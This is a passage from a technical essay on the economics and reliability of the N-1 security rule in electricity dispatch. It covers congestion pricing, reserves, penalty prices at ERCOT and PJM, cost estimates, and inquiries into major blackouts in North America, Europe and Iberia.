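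price at bus i = λ − Σₗ Hₗᵢμₗ

where λ is the cost of one more megawatt at the reference bus, μₗ is the shadow price of limit l, and the sum covers post-outage limits as well as ordinary ones. Take the city as the reference bus. One more megawatt there costs 2, so λ is 2. After an outage, any power from the cheap bus has to use the surviving line, so its shift factor is 1. The price at the cheap bus is 2 − 1 × 1 = 1.

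City customers pay 2 × 200 = 400 an hour. The distant generator receives 100 and the city's generator receives 200. The ISO collects the remaining 100 as congestion revenue, because it pays the distant generator less than it charges city customers for the same power.

The N-1 rule can thus raise what customers pay by more than it raises the cost of generation. Suppose the city needs 199 MW, slightly less than the lines can carry. Without the rule, the price would be 1 at both buses and customers would pay 199 an hour. With the rule, they pay 398, twice as much, while the cost of generation rises by only about half, from 199 to 298. The price of security measures the increase in generation cost.

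### Acting after the outage

Suppose the surviving line can briefly carry 150 MW before it overheats. The ISO could let 150 MW flow from the distant generator and rely on corrective security to bring the flow back to 100 MW after an outage. The city's generator would then produce only 50 MW. The cost would fall to 150 × 1 + 50 × 2 = 250 an hour, and the price of security would fall from 1.5 to 1.25.

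In the mathematics, corrective security gives each outage its own set of new outputs, qᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾. The original outputs must satisfy the short-term limits and the new ones must satisfy the long-term limits. Guler adds a condition on how far apart they can be:

|qᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ − qᵢ| ≤ Δᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the most that generator i can change its output in the time available. In the example, the distant generator has to cut its output by 50 MW and the city's generator has to add 50 MW before the line overheats. If the city's generator could add only 20 MW in that time, the ISO could send no more than 120 MW, and the cost would be 280. Either a faster generator in the city or a stronger line would then lower the cost.

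The saving comes every hour, and the added risk is concentrated in the few minutes after a line fails. During those minutes the city depends on a correct alarm, a working communications link and a generator that responds as expected, none of which it depends on under the preventive dispatch.

Control rooms mix the two approaches. ERCOT has remedial action plans, which set out in advance the steps to take after a particular outage. Where such a plan exists, the operator may let the predicted post-outage flow rise to 98% of a rating higher than the usual emergency rating.

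*Risk-Sensitive Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2025) goes further and changes the objective, which the N-1 rule leaves unchanged. It gives each line outage a probability estimated from historical data, and lets the operator redispatch generators or cut off customers after an outage, at a cost. It then minimizes a measure of cost that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Errors in the outage probabilities or the assumed cost of a blackout would directly affect the dispatch.

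### Reserves for the loss of a generator

Guler notes that corrective action is unavoidable when a generator fails, because arranging flows beforehand cannot replace the missing power. The ISO has to hold contingency reserve, and that can change which plants run.

Suppose demand is 600 MW and three plants offer power. Plant A offers 400 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, B offers 300 MW at $30, and C offers 300 MW at $50. C cannot run below 50 MW.

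| Plant | Output with C off (MW) | Output with C on (MW) | Spare capacity with C on (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| C | 0 | 50 | 250 |
| Hourly cost | $14,000 | $15,000 | |

The cheapest schedule uses only A and B. If A then fails, the grid loses 400 MW and B can add just 100 MW. With C running at its minimum, B and C together have 400 MW to spare, exactly enough to cover the loss of A. This reserve costs $1,000 an hour, which gives a price of security of about 1.07.

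To represent this, the program needs a variable uᵢ that is 1 if plant i is on and 0 if it is off. If Mᵢ is the plant's minimum output and rᵢ is the reserve it holds, the conditions are

- Mᵢuᵢ ≤ qᵢ and qᵢ + rᵢ ≤ Qᵢuᵢ for every plant i
- the reserves of all the other plants add up to at least q_g, for every plant g that might fail

All of the extra $1,000 comes from C's minimum output of 50 MW, which displaces power from B that would have cost $20 less per megawatt-hour. If C could run at zero output and still respond in time, the reserve would add nothing to the cost of energy.

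Response time matters even more. Suppose that C could raise its output by only 100 MW before the deadline, while B could still use all its spare capacity. The cheapest secure schedule would then be 400 MW from A and 200 MW from C, with B running idle so that it could supply 300 MW in an emergency. That schedule costs $18,000 an hour, so C's slow response raises the cost of the same protection from $1,000 to $4,000 an hour.

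It also makes sense to choose energy and reserves together, because the same megawatt of B's capacity can't serve as both. ERCOT's real-time program has chosen them together since December 5, 2025. Its objective has four parts: the cost of energy, the cost of reserves and similar services, a penalty for failing to balance supply and demand, and a penalty for breaching network limits. PJM's program also includes the cost of several kinds of reserve, according to an excerpt from PJM's manual on PS-Wiki.

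### Penalty prices

The penalties allow the program to breach an N-1 limit. Without them, a sudden rise in demand or certain combinations of outages could leave no dispatch that satisfies every condition. The program would then return no solution, even though the ISO must send instructions to its plants within minutes.

Engineers deal with this by allowing an excess sₗ above each flow limit and charging for it. The upper limit becomes Fₗ + sₗ, and the program minimizes

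Σᵢ cᵢqᵢ + Σₗ pₗsₗ

where pₗ is the penalty price per megawatt of excess. The program respects the limit as long as doing so costs less than pₗ per megawatt. In the two-line city, respecting the N-1 limit costs 1 per megawatt. With a penalty price of 10, the program sends 100 MW, as before. With a penalty price of 0.5 it sends 200 MW, because a breach of 100 MW adds only 50 to the objective and saves 100 in fuel.

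ERCOT's real-time penalty price for a post-outage limit is $4,500 per megawatt above 200 kV, $3,500 from 100 to 200 kV and $2,800 below that. The price for a limit on the intact grid is $5,251. The Public Utility Commission of Texas must approve these values. PJM's default in real time is $2,000 for most limits at any voltage, according to its *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factors*.

These sums are large compared with ordinary power prices, but plants often have only a weak effect on the line in question. If two plants' shift factors differ by 2%, reducing the flow on the line by one megawatt means moving 50 MW of output from one plant to the other. With a penalty price of $4,500, the program will do this only if the plants' offers differ by no more than $90 per megawatt-hour. If the shift factors differ by 60%, the offers can differ by up to $2,700.

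ERCOT says it doesn't set the penalties much higher because doing so could cause extreme prices. The penalty price would have to be $100,000 per megawatt for the program to use a $2,000 offer at a 2% shift factor. If the limit still could not be met, the price at a bus with a shift factor of −50% would rise by $50,000 per megawatt-hour. ERCOT says that real-time penalties need only be of the same order as the cost of energy offers. They are not estimates of the damage an outage would do. PJM (2018) similarly justified its $2,000 default by saying that operators had been able to control most overloaded lines for less.

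Penalties are far higher in the day-ahead calculation, when there is more time to find a solution. PJM uses $30,000 in its day-ahead dispatch. ERCOT's market rules require the day-ahead schedule to satisfy the network limits, and ERCOT sets penalties of $300,000 to $1,000,000 for violating post-outage limits, depending on voltage. The penalty is $1,050,000 for violating intact-grid limits at the highest voltages and $5,000,000 for failing to match supply and demand. With these penalties, the program violates post-outage limits before intact-grid limits at the same voltage, and limits on low-voltage lines before those on high-voltage lines.

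Operators can also change a penalty price. According to PJM's *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factor Adjustment Guidelines* (2018), dispatchers compare it with the cost per megawatt of relief from a plant that can ease the load on the line. That cost is the difference between the plant's own cost and the energy price, divided by the plant's shift factor. If energy costs $40, the plant costs $140 and the shift factor is 5%, relief costs $2,000. When a line needs relief that costs more than the penalty price, dispatchers can raise the penalty, usually to 25% above the plant's cost of relief so that small price movements do not undo the change. They can lower it when an expensive plant that provides little relief would otherwise set the price. In January, PJM (2026) cut the day-ahead penalty to $2,000 for a list of limits because they were making it hard to reach a valid solution.

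ERCOT lowers the penalty for some limits that the program keeps breaching. If SCED fails to resolve an overload for more than 20 hours in any 30 days, ERCOT recalculates the penalty price, which can fall to $2,000. It falls further if prices near the line are high enough that a well-placed plant would earn more than $95,000 per megawatt above its estimated running costs in a year. At that point ERCOT also has to look for other remedies, such as recalling lines from maintenance or building new equipment. Lowering the penalty makes sense if its purpose is to attract relief from power plants, since a higher price is useless when no plant can provide any more, but it seems backwards if the penalty is meant to reflect danger. ERCOT's *Change to maximum shadow prices for constraints previously determined as irresolvable* (2025) announced the results of a yearly review of such limits, effective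 January 1, 2026.

Breaches can also distort prices. Several outages may threaten the same line, and each outage has its own limit in SCED. If SCED can satisfy all the limits, usually only the tightest has a shadow price, but if it can't, every breached limit adds its full penalty to the price. At 6:55 a.m. on February 19, 2025, the basic energy price in Texas was about $495 per megawatt-hour, but overlapping limits pushed the calculated price at one location to about $24,481, according to figures in ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2025).

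The Lower Colorado River Authority, a public power supplier, proposed that ERCOT activate only the worst of the overlapping limits, arguing that the others raise customers' costs with no visible benefit. ERCOT's control-room procedure already advised this where the shift factors were nearly identical. ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2026) contains a broader test, which requires only that each plant's shift factors have the same sign. Some market participants objected to dropping the stricter test. They had a point about the mathematics, because when shift factors differ substantially, fixing the worst overload may not fix the rest. ERCOT resisted language that would have bound its operators, and the rule still says they "should" activate only one limit. According to ERCOT's *Align Protocols to Constraint Activation Procedure*, its independent market monitor supported the change and ERCOT's board recommended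 approval on September 15, 2026, leaving the decision to the Texas commission.

PJM met a related problem in Virginia, where a long rebuild of a power line left the Northern Neck peninsula with too few power plants to relieve its remaining lines. The penalty price would have set local prices throughout the work, even though no plant could respond. PJM's tariff instead required it to adjust the line limit in SCED during the rebuild so that prices reflected the plants' actual offers. RTO Insider's *transmission constraint penalty factor (TCPF)* page reports that a federal appeals court upheld FERC's decision to relieve the price spikes.

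The dispatch program applies the N-1 rule less strictly than NERC's standards do. It enforces security limits only up to a set price, and that price has little to do with the risk of a cascade. This counts against the idea that ISOs already run a cautious optimizer. The operator keeps a breach in the program from becoming a lasting breach on the grid.

### When operators override the program

If a line is still over its limit when its penalty price reaches the cap, the market program can do no more to reduce the flow. ERCOT's operators may then switch lines to redirect the flow, start additional plants, or move reserves elsewhere so that well-placed plants can produce more energy. They can also prepare plans to cut off customers, and they have authority to do so immediately if nothing else will bring the grid back within its limits.

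Operators can also override individual plants. SCED keeps each plant's output between a high and a low dispatch limit, the practical versions of Qᵢ and Mᵢ. An operator who needs a plant to produce at least 200 MW raises its low limit to 200 MW. SCED then minimizes cost over the remaining choices.

One reason for an operator to override plant limits manually is an unsolved contingency, an outage for which the power-flow calculation finds no solution. The cause may be faulty data, or the failure may be a sign that voltages would collapse. Under the procedure, the operator reruns the estimate of the grid's current state and, if the problem persists, calls in an engineer. If plants need to change their output, the operator overrides their limits, announces the manual action on ERCOT's website, and logs the reason. Once the calculation solves again, the operator activates the ordinary limit in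 SCED and releases the override after the next run.

Planned maintenance can also call for an override. If a study shows that taking a line out would leave another line at 125% or more of its emergency rating after a further failure, and that a cascade could follow, operators must reduce the flow before the work begins. They try ordinary limits in SCED first and override plants only as a last resort. If the study shows the same overload but no cascade, they may let the work go ahead, activate the limit and tighten it in steps of 5%.

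Operators can add a small margin in normal conditions too. If the flow stays above its target even though plants are available to relieve it, they can lower the limit in the program to as low as 95% of the line's rating.

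## What the security rules cost

No ISO runs a large grid without the N-1 rule, so researchers have to model what that would cost. They usually run a dispatch program twice on the same plants, offers and lines, once with the post-outage limits and once without. The difference in cost is an estimate of the saving from running today's grid without the rule, but it leaves out the losses from any extra blackouts. The saving could be very different on a grid designed without the rule, because owners built today's plants and lines for a grid run under it.

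### Simulations on a five-bus grid

Hajiesmaili and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no earlier analysis of how much security limits add to operating costs. After solving the two-bus case, they ran simulations on the PJM 5-bus system, a small network that researchers use to test dispatch methods. Two generators on one side of the network cost $15 and $20 per megawatt-hour, while those on the other side cost $30 or $40. Three lines with a combined rating of 790 MW connect the two sides.

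With all the demand on the expensive side and plenty of cheap capacity, the price of security was 1 until demand reached about 200 MW. It peaked at 1.47 at about 400 MW, then fell as demand grew further. The two-line city follows the same pattern, but in this network the peak comes at only about half the lines' combined rating, because one line can reach its limit while the others still have room.

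The researchers simplified the network in steps. Removing the 150 MW line, the smallest of the three, raised the peak to 1.53. Adjusting the limits of the other two lines so that both would reach capacity at the same time raised it to 1.55. Setting every generator's cost to $15 on one side and $40 on the other raised it to 1.75. At those costs, the two-bus formula for identical lines gives 1.83. The rule can therefore cost most where a grid most resembles a pair of lines connecting a cheap region to an expensive one.

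The price of security also rose with the amount of cheap power available, as it had in the two-line city. The researchers varied cheap capacity from 0.6 to 1.5 times total demand and tried 500 random patterns of demand. In another test, they held demand on the expensive side at 400 MW and raised demand on the cheap side from 20 to 400 MW. The ratio fell because nearby plants could serve the new demand without using the congested lines.

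These figures are close to worst cases because the model allows neither emergency ratings nor corrective action. But it covers only line failures, so it leaves out the cost of reserves. The ratio of 1.47 shows what the rule could cost at one level of demand on a tiny grid, so applying it to PJM's actual bill would be a mistake.

### Real bids in New England

Guler had tested security rules on data from a real market eight years earlier. The study used ISO New England's network model, the bids and offers that companies submitted between July 2005 and June 2006, and the software the ISO used to clear its day-ahead market. Guler chose representative days from each month and cleared the market for each day under three rules.

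New England's existing rule was stricter than N-1. Besides single outages, it covered the loss of certain pairs of lines into four areas that import power: greater Boston, Connecticut, southwestern Connecticut and the district around Norwalk and Stamford. The ISO secured the grid preventively against single outages and correctively against double outages. One of Guler's alternatives no longer covered double outages, which left an N-1 rule. The other still covered them but required preventive security for them too.

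Guler measured the effect on market surplus, which is the value buyers place on their power minus the amount sellers ask for it. The results differ sharply before and after October 9, 2005, when a buyer with about a quarter of the region's demand changed how it bid. Until then, it had set a price limit on only a tenth of its demand on average and offered to buy the rest at any price. Afterwards, it set price limits on all of its bids.

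| Change to the existing rule | Mean effect on daily surplus before the buyer's change | Mean effect after it |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the double outages, leaving N-1 | +0.91% | +0.11% |
| Secure the double outages preventively | −2.10% | −0.63% |

Dropping the double outages raised surplus by up to 5.06% in a day, and securing them preventively lowered it by up to 6.70%. The days with these largest effects both came before the buyer's change.

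Together, the two effects make up the gap between an N-1 rule and a rule that secures the double outages preventively. In the earlier period the gap is about 3% of surplus, and more than two thirds of it comes from not relying on corrective action. In the later period that share is about 85%. In New England, then, the ISO's use of preventive rather than corrective action added more to cost than the decision to protect against double outages.

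Guler credits the smaller effects in the later period to price-responsive demand. When a limit makes power expensive in Boston, a buyer who has set a maximum price can buy less, so the only purchases lost are those the buyer valued little. The figures fit this account. Dropping the double outages increased purchases by an average of 141 MW before the change and 8 MW after it. But some of the difference may be seasonal, because the earlier period includes July and August, when demand was much higher and lines had different ratings, while the later one runs through winter and spring.

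A buyer that buys less a day ahead may still need the power the next day. Guler therefore ran a second test, covering 160 peak hours, that included the real-time market and held real-time demand fixed. In some of those hours, dropping the double outages saved nothing, and Guler judged the gains small overall. The change moved more money between regions than it saved. On five days that Guler examined closely, sellers in the importing areas lost and buyers there gained, while the opposite happened in the exporting area.

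In the published version, *The economic evaluation of system security criterion selection in the market environment*, Güler and Gross (2010) conclude that a stricter rule need not make the market less efficient if demand responds to prices and operators use corrective action well. In their model, a stricter rule can never increase surplus, so at best the loss is close to zero.

Guler also concluded that New England's existing rule was more appropriate than either alternative. The study only partly supports this, because it ignores how likely an outage is and what damage it would do. It shows that protection beyond N-1 cost little, but not what the N-1 rule itself cost, because all three cases included single outages.

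### Why a small share of surplus can be a large share of cost

Surplus can be many times larger than the cost of generation, so 0.91% of surplus can be far more than 0.91% of that cost. Buyers who will pay any price for electricity don't state what it is worth to them, so Guler had to assume a value. In the real-time test, that value was $1,000 per megawatt-hour, the highest bid the market allowed.

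Suppose demand is 17,000 MW, close to the average in Guler's earlier period, and power costs $60 per megawatt-hour to generate. Generation then costs $1.02 million an hour. If every megawatt-hour is worth $1,000 to its buyer, the surplus is $15.98 million, and 0.91% of it is about $145,000, or 14% of the cost of generation. If each megawatt-hour is worth only $200, the same percentage comes to about $22,000, or 2% of the cost.

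Converting the New England percentages into a price of security therefore requires knowing how much of the surplus came from the value assumed for fixed demand. The percentages are better for comparing rules, because that assumed value cancels out when two rules serve the same fixed demand.

### Congestion payments in PJM

Congestion costs, the difference that full lines create between what customers pay and what generators receive, are easier to find. In PJM they rose by 80.9% in 2025 to $3.17 billion, according to findings by its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, reported in the local news article *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not* (MyChesCo). Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion that year, according to Utility Dive, so congestion was 4.7% of that.

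The share has since grown. In the first half of 2026, congestion cost about $3.54 billion, up from $1.26 billion a year earlier, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge*. Monitoring Analytics (2026) put the total cost of wholesale power for those six months at $46.34 billion, so congestion made up 7.6%. A severe winter storm distorts this share, as wholesale power cost $15.18 billion in January alone, compared with $5.47 billion in March.

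Congestion payments usually exceed the resource cost of the N-1 rule, which is the extra fuel and other inputs that generators use because of it, since many of the payments are transfers. PJM returns part of the money to customers through rights to congestion revenue, but in part of a recent planning year customers recovered only 59.4% of what they had paid. MyChesCo reports that PJM's market monitor blames the shortfall on the design of the market for those rights.

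Congestion charges also apply to all the power that crosses a full line, but the rule raises the cost only of the power it keeps off the line. If the two-line city needed 110 MW, the rule would add 10 an hour to generation costs, and the ISO would collect 100 an hour in congestion revenue. Some lines would be full even without the rule. If the city needed 300 MW, dropping the rule would save 100 an hour in generation costs, but congestion revenue would rise from 100 to 200 an hour because the lines would still be full and would carry twice as much power.

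Congestion revenue sets a rough ceiling on what dropping the N-1 rule could save. The revenue from a limit equals the limit multiplied by its shadow price, which is the saving from one more megawatt of capacity. Each further megawatt saves no more than the one before it, so raising all the limits by a quarter can save at most a quarter of the congestion revenue, as long as the same plants are running. With five identical parallel lines and no emergency ratings, dropping the rule would raise capacity by exactly a quarter. If that were typical of PJM's congested lines, the saving in 2025 could not have exceeded about $790 million, or 1.2% of the wholesale bill. With only two lines, capacity would double and the ceiling would be the full $3.17 billion in congestion revenue.

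Penalty prices further weaken the link between congestion and fuel costs. In Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), the penalties for exceeding line limits account for $14.75 of the average real-time price of $72.54 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up from $5.32 a year earlier. Multiplying $14.75 by all the megawatt-hours customers used gives $5.97 billion, more than the total congestion cost for the same months. The two figures differ because customers buy most of their power at day-ahead prices, and because a higher price at a customer's location can go to a local generator instead of becoming congestion revenue.

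The monitor, Monitoring Analytics, objects to how PJM applies these penalties. PJM often lowers a line's limit in SCED, typically by 5%, and the program then charges the penalty for exceeding the reduced limit. This happened in 95% of cases where flow exceeded a limit on 500 kV equipment in the first half of 2026. The monitor considers the penalty wrong about 94% of the time when it results from such a reduction, and wants PJM to stop lowering limits without substantial supporting analysis. The reductions add to the margin that the line's rating already provides, and the monitor treats them as an expensive mistake. They aren't clear evidence of caution, however, because the monitor says their purpose is to trigger the penalty price.

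### Reserves and spare lines

Congestion figures omit two other costs of security. The first is contingency reserve, the capacity kept ready to replace lost supply. From January to July 2026, PJM's customers paid $124 million directly for its three classes, or 0.2% of a wholesale bill of $56.71 billion. The effect on energy prices was larger. Monitoring Analytics attributes 2.6% of the average real-time price in the first half of the year to shifting plants between producing energy and providing services such as reserves.

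The second is the cost of building the grid. Transmission charges came to $9.43 billion in the same seven months, or 16.6% of the bill. Some of that money pays for lines that exist only because planners had to provide a spare path, but the monitor's accounts do not separate them from lines the grid would need anyway. If a fifth of the charges were due to the N-1 rule, they would make up 3.3% of the bill, more than the ceiling on dispatch savings in the five-line example.

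### A costly margin in Texas

Reserve costs led to a public dispute in Texas. In June 2023, ERCOT introduced the ERCOT Contingency Reserve Service (ECRS), its first new reserve product in more than two decades. ERCOT paid power plants, batteries and large customers to hold capacity out of the energy market in case supply suddenly fell short.

ERCOT's independent market monitor, Potomac Economics, argued that this created "artificial scarcity". With capacity held back on hot afternoons, the dispatch program had to accept much more expensive offers, which set the price for everyone. The monitor first estimated that ECRS had added more than $8 billion to wholesale costs in three months, then raised that estimate to more than $12 billion, according to Energy Connects' *Texas to Revisit Power-Reserve Policies After Grid Watchdog’s Concerns*. Insurance Journal's *Texas Got Early Warnings About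 Costly Grid Policy, Records Show* (2024) reported that the monitor also found the service had done little for reliability.

ERCOT first said that the $12 billion was an estimate of what it might have saved by not reserving the capacity, if generators had otherwise behaved the same way, and not a direct cost (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). In a fact sheet updated in July 2024, ERCOT (2023) called the figures "absolutely false" and put the cost of buying ECRS in 2023 at $669 million. It said most buyers had fixed their energy prices well in advance and so did not pay the real-time price. It attributed much of that summer's price increase to heat and growing demand, which exceeded 80,000 MW 49 times in 2023 and only once in 2022.

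The two sides were measuring different things. Suppose holding back 2,000 MW raises the price from $100 to $1,000 per megawatt-hour for an hour when demand is 80,000 MW. At the real-time price, customers would pay $72 million more. But if the capacity held back would have cost about $100 per megawatt-hour to run, replacing it adds at most $1.8 million to the cost of generation, which is the resource cost, and the rest is a transfer to generators. ERCOT's $669 million is a third quantity, the amount it paid for the reserve itself. Neither side published the resource cost.

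As ERCOT pointed out, advance purchases limited how much customers lost in 2023. This is a weaker defence of the policy, because sellers who expect high real-time prices will ask for more in their next fixed-price contracts. A lasting increase would eventually reach most customers. The consultancy Aurora gave ERCOT better support in *Weather and Thermal Plant Outages Rather Than Ancillary Services Drove High Wholesale Prices*, which allowed for the effects of extreme heat and plant failures and concluded that these were the main causes of the price spikes.

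By its own count, ERCOT released the ECRS reserve 52 times between June 2023 and May 2024. Sixteen releases were to restore frequency after a large plant failed, the kind of event the N-1 rule covers. Another 19 covered expected ten-minute changes in demand net of wind and solar output, and 10 added supply around sunset on days with high demand and little wind. The other seven relieved overloads in South Texas that might have cascaded. Even an accurate estimate of what ECRS cost would therefore overstate the cost of guarding against single failures in Texas.

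The Texas commission said that ECRS had "played a key role" in keeping power on, but promised to re-evaluate how ERCOT bought reserves. The largest change was the real-time program that has chosen energy and reserves together since December 2025. ERCOT (2026) projected that it would save more than $1 billion a year. By February, *Commercial Markets Update* (Collins, 2026), an ERCOT vice president's report to its board, described early benefits, including far fewer orders to start plants for reliability.

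The argument about margins continued into August 2026, when *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT*, by the monitoring team's director (McDonald, 2026), still listed the method for setting reserve quantities under "conservative operations". McDonald also noted that the full price of electricity rose by only 13.8% in 2025, while the price of natural gas rose by 61%. The new program can explain little of that difference, because it ran for less than four weeks of the year. Reserve costs had already begun to fall in 2024, when RTO Insider's *ERCOT ESRs, Solar Production Lessen AS Costs* credited batteries and solar plants with reducing them.

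ERCOT designed ECRS and reviews each year how much of it to buy, so the episode is better evidence than ERCOT's compliance with the N-1 rule that an ISO will choose caution. But that caution took the form of a fixed quantity of reserve, and ERCOT's biggest remedy for the expense was a program that looks for savings across more choices at once, which is the opposite of using an AI that deliberately optimizes less.

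### A plausible range

For a large ISO, the price of security in dispatch is probably slightly above 1 over a year. In PJM, energy payments made up 60% of the 2025 bill, or about $40 billion. Generators' costs are lower, because most plants receive more than they ask for. If those costs were half of energy payments, a saving of $790 million from dropping the rule would put the price of security at about 1.04. Counting every dollar of congestion as a saving would put it at about 1.19, which is better read as a ceiling than an estimate.

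The cost at a given place and hour can fall well outside that range. It is zero when no post-outage limit binds, and it reached 47% of the cost of generation in the five-bus simulations. Reserves and spare lines would add to the yearly figure, and the lines could add the most.

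## Blackouts the rule prevents and blackouts it misses

Customers mostly don't notice the benefit of these costs. When lightning knocks out a line, the other lines have enough spare capacity to carry its power, and nobody loses supply. Single failures like this happen every day in North America, while the blackouts that lead to public inquiries come years apart.

### What the outage figures show

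NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) covers the 2024 performance of a grid with about 30,000 circuits above 100 kV. Adding up its hourly rates for each cause gives about 0.7 unplanned incidents an hour, or roughly 6,100 a year, in which transmission equipment automatically dropped out of service. Weather, including lightning, starts about 31% of these incidents, and equipment failures on lines and in substations about 23%.

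Very few transmission incidents leave customers without power. About 4,200 incidents a year have causes other than weather or lightning. In 2024, six transmission events unrelated to weather cut off enough customers to meet NERC's reporting criteria, or about one for every 700 incidents. The median loss was 86 MW.

Customers also tend to keep their power when a power plant fails. NERC examined 145 frequency disturbances in 2024 across North America's four large grids. The closest call was in the West, where the frequency fell to within 0.334 hertz of the level at which automatic equipment begins to cut off customers.

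This record is what one would expect if the N-1 rule works, but it can't show how much the rule contributed, because tree trimming, better relays and lines built for other reasons also prevent blackouts. As in the two-line city, the rule makes a difference only when the cheapest dispatch would have overloaded a surviving line after an outage. Measuring its effect would require counting the outages that happened while the matching post-outage limit was restricting the dispatch, and NERC's totals don't separate those from the rest.

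The count of six also leaves out the worst days. Hurricanes Helene and Milton together knocked out more than 400 pieces of transmission equipment, and over 4.7 million customers lost power, many of them because of damage to local distribution lines, which the N-1 rule doesn't cover. Supply emergencies are a separate problem. Operators ordered customers cut off for 70.5 hours in the cold of February 2021 and for 56.5 hours during a heatwave and a winter storm in 2022. They gave no such orders in 2023 and cut customers off for 26 minutes in 2024, after a generator and the plants called on to replace it failed. 2025 may look worse, at least in the West, where the *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) from WECC, the regional reliability body, notes a significant outage in the last quarter of the year.

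### Three grids outside the rule

Inquiries into large blackouts provide better evidence about cause. Investigators of the 2003, 2006 and 2011 blackouts found that the grid had stopped meeting the N-1 rule before it collapsed, and that the people responsible for running it did not know.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's 2004 *Final Report on the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* found that the grid around Cleveland and Akron was secure until 3:05 p.m., when the local utility, FirstEnergy, lost a 345 kV line that had touched a tree while carrying less than half its rated load. Losing another line could now overload the remaining ones. NERC's voluntary rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to restore its margin, but its alarm software had failed about 50 minutes earlier and its operators did not realize it. MISO, which was supposed to monitor the wider region,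 missed the danger because its program for estimating the state of the grid was not working properly. A second line touched a tree and tripped at 3:32, and a third did the same at 3:41, both loaded below their ratings. Just before 4:06 an overloaded fourth line tripped, and the cascade that followed left about 50 million people without power. The task force calculated that cutting off about 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the cascade.

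The second line failed 26 minutes after the first, four minutes before FirstEnergy's deadline to act. A more alert utility might have acted sooner, but it could also have met the deadline and still lost the second line. The line ratings were also wrong in practice, because they assumed that nothing had grown up under the lines.

On November 4, 2006, the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a double-circuit line over the river Ems so a cruise ship could pass underneath. UCTE, the association that then coordinated continental Europe's grids, found in its final report that E.ON Netz's network no longer met the N-1 rule after the switching. The loss of one more line, between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf, was enough to start a cascade. E.ON Netz's staff had judged the situation from experience instead of running a full calculation. They also did not know that the neighbouring operator, RWE, had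 set the protection at its end of that line to trip at a lower current than they assumed. When the flow on the line rose, they changed the connections in a substation, expecting this to reduce it, but the flow increased and the line tripped within seconds. Europe's grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power.

The outage of September 8, 2011 began when a technician in Arizona missed a step while switching equipment, which tripped a 500 kV line carrying power towards San Diego. Eleven minutes later San Diego was dark, and about 2.7 million customer accounts in Arizona, southern California and Mexico had lost power. The joint FERC and NERC staff report, *Arizona-Southern California Outages on September 8, 2011* (2012), concluded that operators had not been running the system in a secure N-1 state. When the 500 kV line tripped, its power moved onto lower-voltage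 networks and overloaded two transformers belonging to the Imperial Irrigation District, a local utility. The district's software had already shown that losing one transformer would overload the other enough to trip it, but the operator on duty was not watching that display. Neighbouring operators had little chance of noticing the risk because their models left out much of the lower-voltage equipment.

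All three cases support the rule, since a grid that had met it throughout would probably have survived the next failure. They also show how much the rule depends on someone knowing the grid's current state. But inquiries follow disasters, and a grid can drift out of compliance many times without anyone noticing or anything failing. In late 2018, according to NERC, one company found that its operators could not clearly tell when certain overloads breached an interconnection reliability operating limit. It installed automatic tracking, and its reported breaches jumped. The eastern grids recorded 38 breaches longer than ten minutes in 2019, the highest total on record, but part of that apparent deterioration came from better detection. They recorded only one in 2024.

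### The voltage cascade in Spain and Portugal

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power within seconds. The trade publication Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Nearly 60 million people live in the area, and the last of them waited about 17 hours for power to return, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. Its presentation of the results, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), calls this the first European blackout caused by overvoltage.

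The 2003 cascade spread because too few lines were carrying too much power, whereas in Spain the lines were, if anything, too lightly loaded. Alternating current needs reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Local voltage falls when there is too little reactive power and rises when there is too much. Heavily loaded lines absorb it and lightly loaded lines produce it, so voltage tends to rise when flows are low. Operators can hold the voltage down by using power plants or shunt reactors, which are large coils, to absorb reactive power.

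The panel's account runs as follows:

1. Around midday, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. The Spanish and French operators damped the swings with measures from an agreed protocol. These left some lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits.
2. During the swings the voltage had at times been low, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors. Staff had to reconnect them manually, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use.
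3. Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When they reduced output quickly, they also absorbed less. Some conventional plants did not provide the voltage support that the rules called for.
4. At 12:32:57 a generation site's transformer tripped in the province of Granada. The grid lost 355 MW and the reactive power absorption that came with it.
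5. The voltage kept rising. At 12:33:16 another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, and a second later 928 MW disconnected across five provinces. Each loss removed more absorption and pushed the voltage higher for the plants that remained.
6. Small generators such as rooftop solar panels shut down as well. Local networks then drew more from the transmission grid, which changed the flows again and left some lines even less loaded.
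7. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:21 all its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened. Automatic equipment cut off customers to stop the falling frequency, but it could not stop a collapse that high voltage was driving.

The separation came only 24 seconds after the transformer trip. The early losses were not extraordinary in megawatts. The three in the list add up to 2,010 MW, and EPRI (2025), a US electricity research institute, judged in a presentation that Iberia had enough reserve for the loss of 2,000 MW, the equivalent of two nuclear units. More plants tripped in the following seconds, taking the total beyond 3,000 MW, but by then the voltage was out of control. Reserves that replace missing energy do not necessarily absorb reactive power in the right place.

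Spain also had little room between normal and dangerous voltage. Its upper operating limit on the 400 kV network was 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* (2026) reports that generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, so a plant might lawfully disconnect at a voltage within the operator's legal limit.

### Whether Spain met the N-1 rule

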